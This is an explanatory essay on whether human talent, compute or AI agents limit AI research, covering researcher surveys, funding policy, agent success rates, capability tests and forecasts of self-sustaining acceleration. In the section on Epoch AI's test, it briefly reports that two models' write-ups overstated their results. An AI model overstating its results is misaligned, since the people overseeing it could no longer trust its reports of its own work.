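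The budget question is the most useful of these because it shows how much respondents would value more of each input. Almost anyone would call skill important, even in a department with plenty of skilled people. Compute still mattered, as 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little of it.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven progress in AI over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table gives the percentage of respondents who strongly agreed with each answer.

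| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Three years before Sutskever announced a new age of research, these researchers expected better methods to matter more than compute. But they ranked "more researchers" last for the next decade. They may have thought the field needed better people or ideas rather than more people, or that someone else would have to fund the extra staff.

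Academics were no more worried about future compute than people in industry. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and her co-author Ronnie Kinoshita explained that academics without much compute had already chosen topics that did not need it. A survey of people who have adapted to a shortage will understate its effects. Someone who gave up on training large models in 2018 and now studies small robots can truthfully answer that compute is not a problem. CSET also reports in its own summary that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry, but the people who cared most about it may have left before the survey.

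The survey answers are a poor guide to frontier work in 2026. The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, and few respondents can have worked on the largest models of the time. Those who used the most compute were also the most worried about getting enough. If frontier training compute has kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, it is now some 400 times what it was in mid-2022. AI systems also now write much of the code that respondents wanted to hire programmers to write. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey, but frontier companies spend about two thirds of their budgets on compute, so their managers would probably answer differently.

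### Incentives in the United States, China and Europe

Universities in many countries judge young researchers by their publications, which can discourage the kind of work that Hinton did. Suppose a researcher needs four papers in six years to win a permanent post. Safe work yields a paper in 90% of years, while risky work yields one in only 20%, but each risky paper is worth ten ordinary ones to the field. The risky work is more than twice as valuable on average, yet a researcher who chooses it has less than a 2% chance of winning the post, compared with 98% for one who chooses safe work.

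Chinese universities have relied heavily on publication targets. In 2020 the government told them to rely less on paper counts and to stop paying cash bonuses for papers. But the targets also give researchers a strong reason to publish, which has probably helped increase China's share of NeurIPS papers.

China also gives special training to small groups of very able students. The best-known example is the Yao Class at Tsinghua University, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao started in 2005 after leaving Princeton. It takes a few dozen undergraduates a year, many of them medallists in national or international competitions, and introduces them to research early. Its graduates include the founders of the Chinese AI company Megvii and professors at Princeton and Stanford. Their success doesn't show how much the class taught them, because they were exceptional before they arrived. A fair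 test would compare its graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

In the United States, the main change since 2025 has been in funding. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), affecting about 3,800 projects. The president's proposed budget for 2026 would have cut the NIH by 39% and the NSF by 55%. The NSF cut would matter more for AI, since the NSF pays for much of the basic computer science research in American universities.

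A less visible change was a rule requiring agencies to pay for all the years of a grant upfront. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and gives out five-year grants of $1 million a year. Normally it has 100 grants running and awards 20 new ones each year. In the first year under the rule, it still owes $80 million on old grants, so the remaining $20 million pays for only four new ones. Over four years it awards 40 grants instead of 80, and then returns to 20 a year. Researchers who win a grant are more secure, but young scientists looking for their first grant in those four years have less chance of getting one.

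In March 2025 Azoulay and colleagues surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical laboratories. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The share who were likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. The sample came from an existing study of laboratory management, so people were not selected for having grievances, but only 8.3% replied. Biomedical scientists depend more on the NIH than AI researchers do, and fewer rich employers compete for them, so a similar loss of confidence in computer science might send more people to companies than to other countries.

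Good conditions for basic research do not supply the money to build on it. Europe has some of the most patient research funding, with European Research Council grants that last up to five years and let applicants choose their own topics. But no European company leads at the frontier. Ahmed told MIT that Europe has the talent but offers less incentive to do the research there. Google bought London-founded DeepMind in 2014, a year after it bought Hinton's startup.

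Governments also try to give academics compute. European researchers can apply for free time on publicly funded supercomputers, and the United States has run a pilot of a National AI Research Resource. The full American proposal would have cost $2.25 billion, according to Gelles and colleagues. At Dylan Patel's prices, that would pay for roughly five to seven pre-training runs the size of the one for Anthropic's Mythos. The same money could instead pay for the compute behind 375 to 2,250 published innovations, if each takes $1 million to $6 million of compute by 2028, as the trend in Barnett's catalogue implies. Public compute on this scale could let universities keep inventing methods, though it can't turn them into frontier companies.

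AI companies have also begun to help academic researchers. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to give up to 200,000 of them free access to its models, and that Anthropic gives scientists credits for using Claude. This helps researchers who use AI more than those who want to invent new ways of training it, because the second group needs control of the chips.

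### How AI affects the wish to become a researcher

Mathematicians were among the first academics to see AI systems do the central part of their job. In autumn 2026 Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early-career mathematicians how they felt about this. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdocs.

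*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a survey in which about 70% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. AI had made 77% of respondents less motivated to do research and 10% of them more motivated. Finding a tenured job would become harder, according to 76%, and easier, according to 7%. The survey took place before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

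A questionnaire that spreads from friend to friend probably attracts worried people, so the true percentages may be lower. The main question also measured only a change in likelihood, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would give the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. People may worry less as they get used to the new tools, or more as the tools improve.

The comments DeepTech describes are more informative about research culture. Some respondents no longer discuss unfinished work at conferences or list future directions at the end of a paper, because someone could use a strong model to do the work first. One group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, and they agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed an AI-generated proof. Apprenticeship also suffers, for example when students take a difficulty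 to their supervisor, who tells them to ask the AI.

Money also discourages people. More than 60% of respondents who use AI for research pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. One respondent pointed out that a university could hire a postdoc for $40,000 a year or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. Some senior mathematicians suggest that people could specialise in explaining proofs found by machines, but more than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that. They had chosen mathematics mainly to understand a subject deeply and to create or enjoy something beautiful, while solving problems ranked third.

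AI companies may at first get more applicants. Mathematicians who give up on universities have skills that these companies want, and *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026) reports that one winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, left academia for OpenAI on the day he received it. The number of applicants could later fall if fewer students start doctorates in mathematics, because fewer people would have that training in the 2030s. The survey cannot show which effect will be larger, because its question was about leaving academic mathematics, not where people would go.

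AI also makes it harder to recognise talent. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. They propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and joint work. As AI systems write more conference papers, companies that use those papers to find promising students will face the same problem. Recruiters need hours of conversation to learn how well each candidate thinks, compared with minutes to count papers.

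## Does human talent still matter once AI systems do research?

A company that cannot find enough good researchers can now run many copies of an AI model at once for any research task the model can do. It can therefore add research labour by buying more chips for inference.

### How chips become researchers

In Whitfill and Wu's model of research, labour then has two parts:

L = H + A × K<sub>inf</sub> / c

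H is the number of human researchers. K<sub>inf</sub> is the inference compute the company uses for research, and c is the amount needed to run one AI system as good as a human researcher. A is the quality of the company's methods, set at 1 when such a system first exists. Better methods let the same chips do more, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers without adding chips or staff.

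Two invented countries show what this does to the value of a large population.

| | Human researchers | AI researchers | Total | Total once methods are ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, few chips | 100,000 | 5,000 | 105,000 | 150,000 |
| Few people, many chips | 10,000 | 200,000 | 210,000 | 2,010,000 |

Before AI could do research, the first country had ten times as many researchers as the second. Afterwards, counting both humans and AI, it has half as many, and once methods improve tenfold it has about a thirteenth as many. Births also matter less. If each country lost a fifth of its human researchers after that improvement, research labour would fall by 13% in the first and 0.1% in the second. Children born in 2025 will not become researchers until about 2050, so AI could weaken the link between population and progress long before they start work.

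The formula assumes that AI systems can do everything a researcher does. If they can do only part of the job, the remaining human skills may become more valuable. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week writing code and running experiments, and 20% choosing what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the first part instantly and for free, the researcher can handle at most five times as many projects, however many chips the company buys. Each hour of judgement now directs five times as much work, so an improvement in research taste is worth about five times as much, provided the company has the compute for the extra experiments. People whose main skill is writing code become less valuable as researchers. Judgement keeps its higher value only until AI can do that part too.

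### What agents do at OpenAI

The most detailed figures from everyday work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates how often agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor) finished research tasks without human help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

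Agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

How much labour this saves depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and succeeds at 46% of them. The successes save 13.8 hours. If someone needs half an hour to check each attempt, the net saving is almost nine hours. If each check takes an hour and a half, checking takes 15 hours, which is more than the agent saves.

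The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than half of the roughly $1 million a year that most researchers at frontier companies earn. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million a year. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than the list price, but they occupy chips that it could use for experiments or customers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

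OpenAI itself estimated both these success rates and the human working times. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates the models' improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understates it if they have started handing over harder tasks.

People still set the direction of the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of what agents did. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's researchers also had much more compute by then, so the agents may not be the only cause.

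### Tests against people

Models do much better on self-contained tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

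OpenAI's agents finished slightly less than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their time horizon in ordinary work was probably about three hours, a ninth of METR's highest figure. Errors in METR's human completion times are unlikely to explain so large a gap. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

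Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A likely reason is that a test comes with clear instructions and a way to mark the answer, while a task at work may depend on undocumented code or what a colleague had in mind.

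Models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July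 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the questions' original authors rejected both results.

Epoch AI's test was small, with only one method and two questions. It was also hard, because it compared the models with a human idea that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably fail to match that idea too. The test therefore shows that these models could not replace the people who have the best ideas, but it doesn't show how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

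A general inability to have new ideas is also an unlikely explanation, since AI systems found original proofs of famous conjectures in the same year. A computer can check each step of a proof, but testing a training method takes expensive experiments.

### Has AI already sped up AI research?

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised trial, tested how much a better model helps a person. Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey, but the trial was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure.

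METR also studied a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

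Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public evidence does not rule out other causes of faster progress. Anthropic was on course to more than double its compute during 2026, which would have sped up its progress even without AI systems doing research. The measured acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for reinforcement learning.

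### When would progress sustain itself?

Better methods produce better models, which can do more of the research that produces better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make AI capabilities grow faster and faster without more people or chips. Even if AI does all the research, progress will slow down if each discovery makes the next one harder to find and better models do not make up for the added difficulty.

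Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

r × e × s > 1

Here r is the return to research, the long-run percentage improvement in methods from 1% more research effort. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The term s converts improvements in methods into points on that index.

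Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which gives a return of 1. They take s to be 6.5, based on the past relationship between compute and index scores. The condition then requires e to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For a model to gain one point on the index, a company's methods must get about 15% better. With a return of 1, the company then needs 15% more research effort to keep improving its methods at the same percentage rate. Progress accelerates if a model that is one point better adds more than this threshold to the company's research effort. If it adds less, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

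The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic launched its coding agent with in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so on this calculation the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

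The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their own productivity. Labour is also only one input to research, and companies spend heavily on another, experimental compute. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by 59%, or about 3% per point.

But the benefit per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit of each point is growing. METR's trial of Fable 5 is close to the kind of evidence they ask for. If all research sped up as much as that one task did, the figure would pass 15% as long as the two models were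 no more than about four points apart.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast methods and research effort have grown.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

Epoch AI's best guess for early 2026 was that methods were improving tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the estimate of 9% already meets the threshold. But companies now use so much compute for coding agents that research effort may have grown much more than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether the loop has closed.

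Even if progress did accelerate, the acceleration might be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and that AI agents can improve only one of them. If they make that process 100 times as efficient, training still takes 50.5% of the original compute. Further work on the same process can save almost nothing, so progress stalls until somebody improves the other one.

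### What would still be scarce?

If research taste stays scarce, progress will depend on the people who have it. OpenAI's figures on planning and METR's tests of judgement both support this. Taste is also hard to teach a model, because reinforcement learning works best when a grader can score an attempt quickly, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

Some evidence suggests the human advantage is already shrinking. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, compared the decisions of human researchers with Claude's. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, but Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic ran this comparison on its own model. Picking the better next step in a project is also easier than starting a new line of research, which Sutskever thinks the field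 needs.

Others expect experimental compute to limit progress. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If that elasticity is below 1, compute caps research effort, and Whitfill and Wu show that methods could then improve explosively only if φ were above 1, meaning that past discoveries made further percentage gains easier. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

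If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is much weaker, requiring only that φ + λ exceed 1, where λ allows for duplicated work. With illustrative values of 0.5 for φ and 0.7 for λ, the sum is 1.2 and methods improve explosively. If the elasticity is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's share. With a share of one third, the sum is about 0.73 and there is no explosion. The forecast therefore depends on the elasticity, and estimates from the available data are either 2.58 or roughly zero.

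Buying more inference compute may also add less research than the formula for L implies. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. An agent found its first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. If copies of an agent all stop making progress at the same point, a thousand of them are worth much less than a thousand different researchers. The agent's result comes from a single run, however, and newer models may get further.

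Perhaps neither taste nor experimental compute will hold progress back for long. METR saw no such limit at Anthropic. The two problems could also ease together, because a model with better judgement would need fewer experiments to find a good method. Chips would still be valuable, since the AI systems doing the research would need them to run.

### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moves its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already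 speeding up one company's research, so the reliability of the forecasts depends on that estimate.

Earlier forecasters expected much less acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with the efficiency of methods, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) gave an 8% chance. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 already extends to threefold, although that range is for capabilities rather than effective compute.

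People who expect slower change doubt that success on tests will carry over to messy work. Naam argues that time horizons inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts had implied. Progress may also need larger training runs or better data, which more AI researchers alone cannot supply. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

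Companies might also choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to do so voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

If the AI Futures Project is right, a country has about a year to benefit from being better than others at training or attracting human AI researchers. Sutskever estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, which would give students now at university time to contribute to AI research.

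### Many researchers or many chips?

A country's prospects depend on which input stays scarce.

| What stays scarce | Many researchers, few chips | Few researchers, many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Its best people become more valuable, if they can get compute | It needs to recruit a small number of people with good judgement |
| Experimental compute | More researchers, human or AI, add little | It can lead with a modest workforce |
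| Neither | It can run few AI researchers, so its advantage in people shrinks | It can run many AI researchers and gains the most |

The first country does best if taste stays scarce, but even then its position is insecure. A few people may be able to direct a lot of AI labour, and they can move to wherever the chips are. The second country could try to hire them, so its immigration rules would matter more than its birth rate.

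A shortage of chips also makes human researchers less productive, because they have fewer agents to help them. If a leading Chinese company gave each of 1,000 researchers as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher uses, that AI would be worth $600 million a year at list prices. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic can earn up to $50 million a year from a megawatt, so the Chinese company would need at least 12 megawatts of the 100 to 200 he thinks it has. Giving each researcher as much as OpenAI's heaviest users get would take at least 115 megawatts and leave little or nothing for experiments and customers. Anthropic could give 1,000 researchers that much with about 2% of the compute it expects to have at the end of 2026.

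However, a country that wants AI systems to do research needs a capable model as well as chips, and frontier companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. A country with large data centres but no frontier company would have to rent access to a foreign model, which the company or its government could cut off, or run an open-weight model that is some months behind. If AI research is speeding up, a lag of the same length will mean a growing difference in ability.
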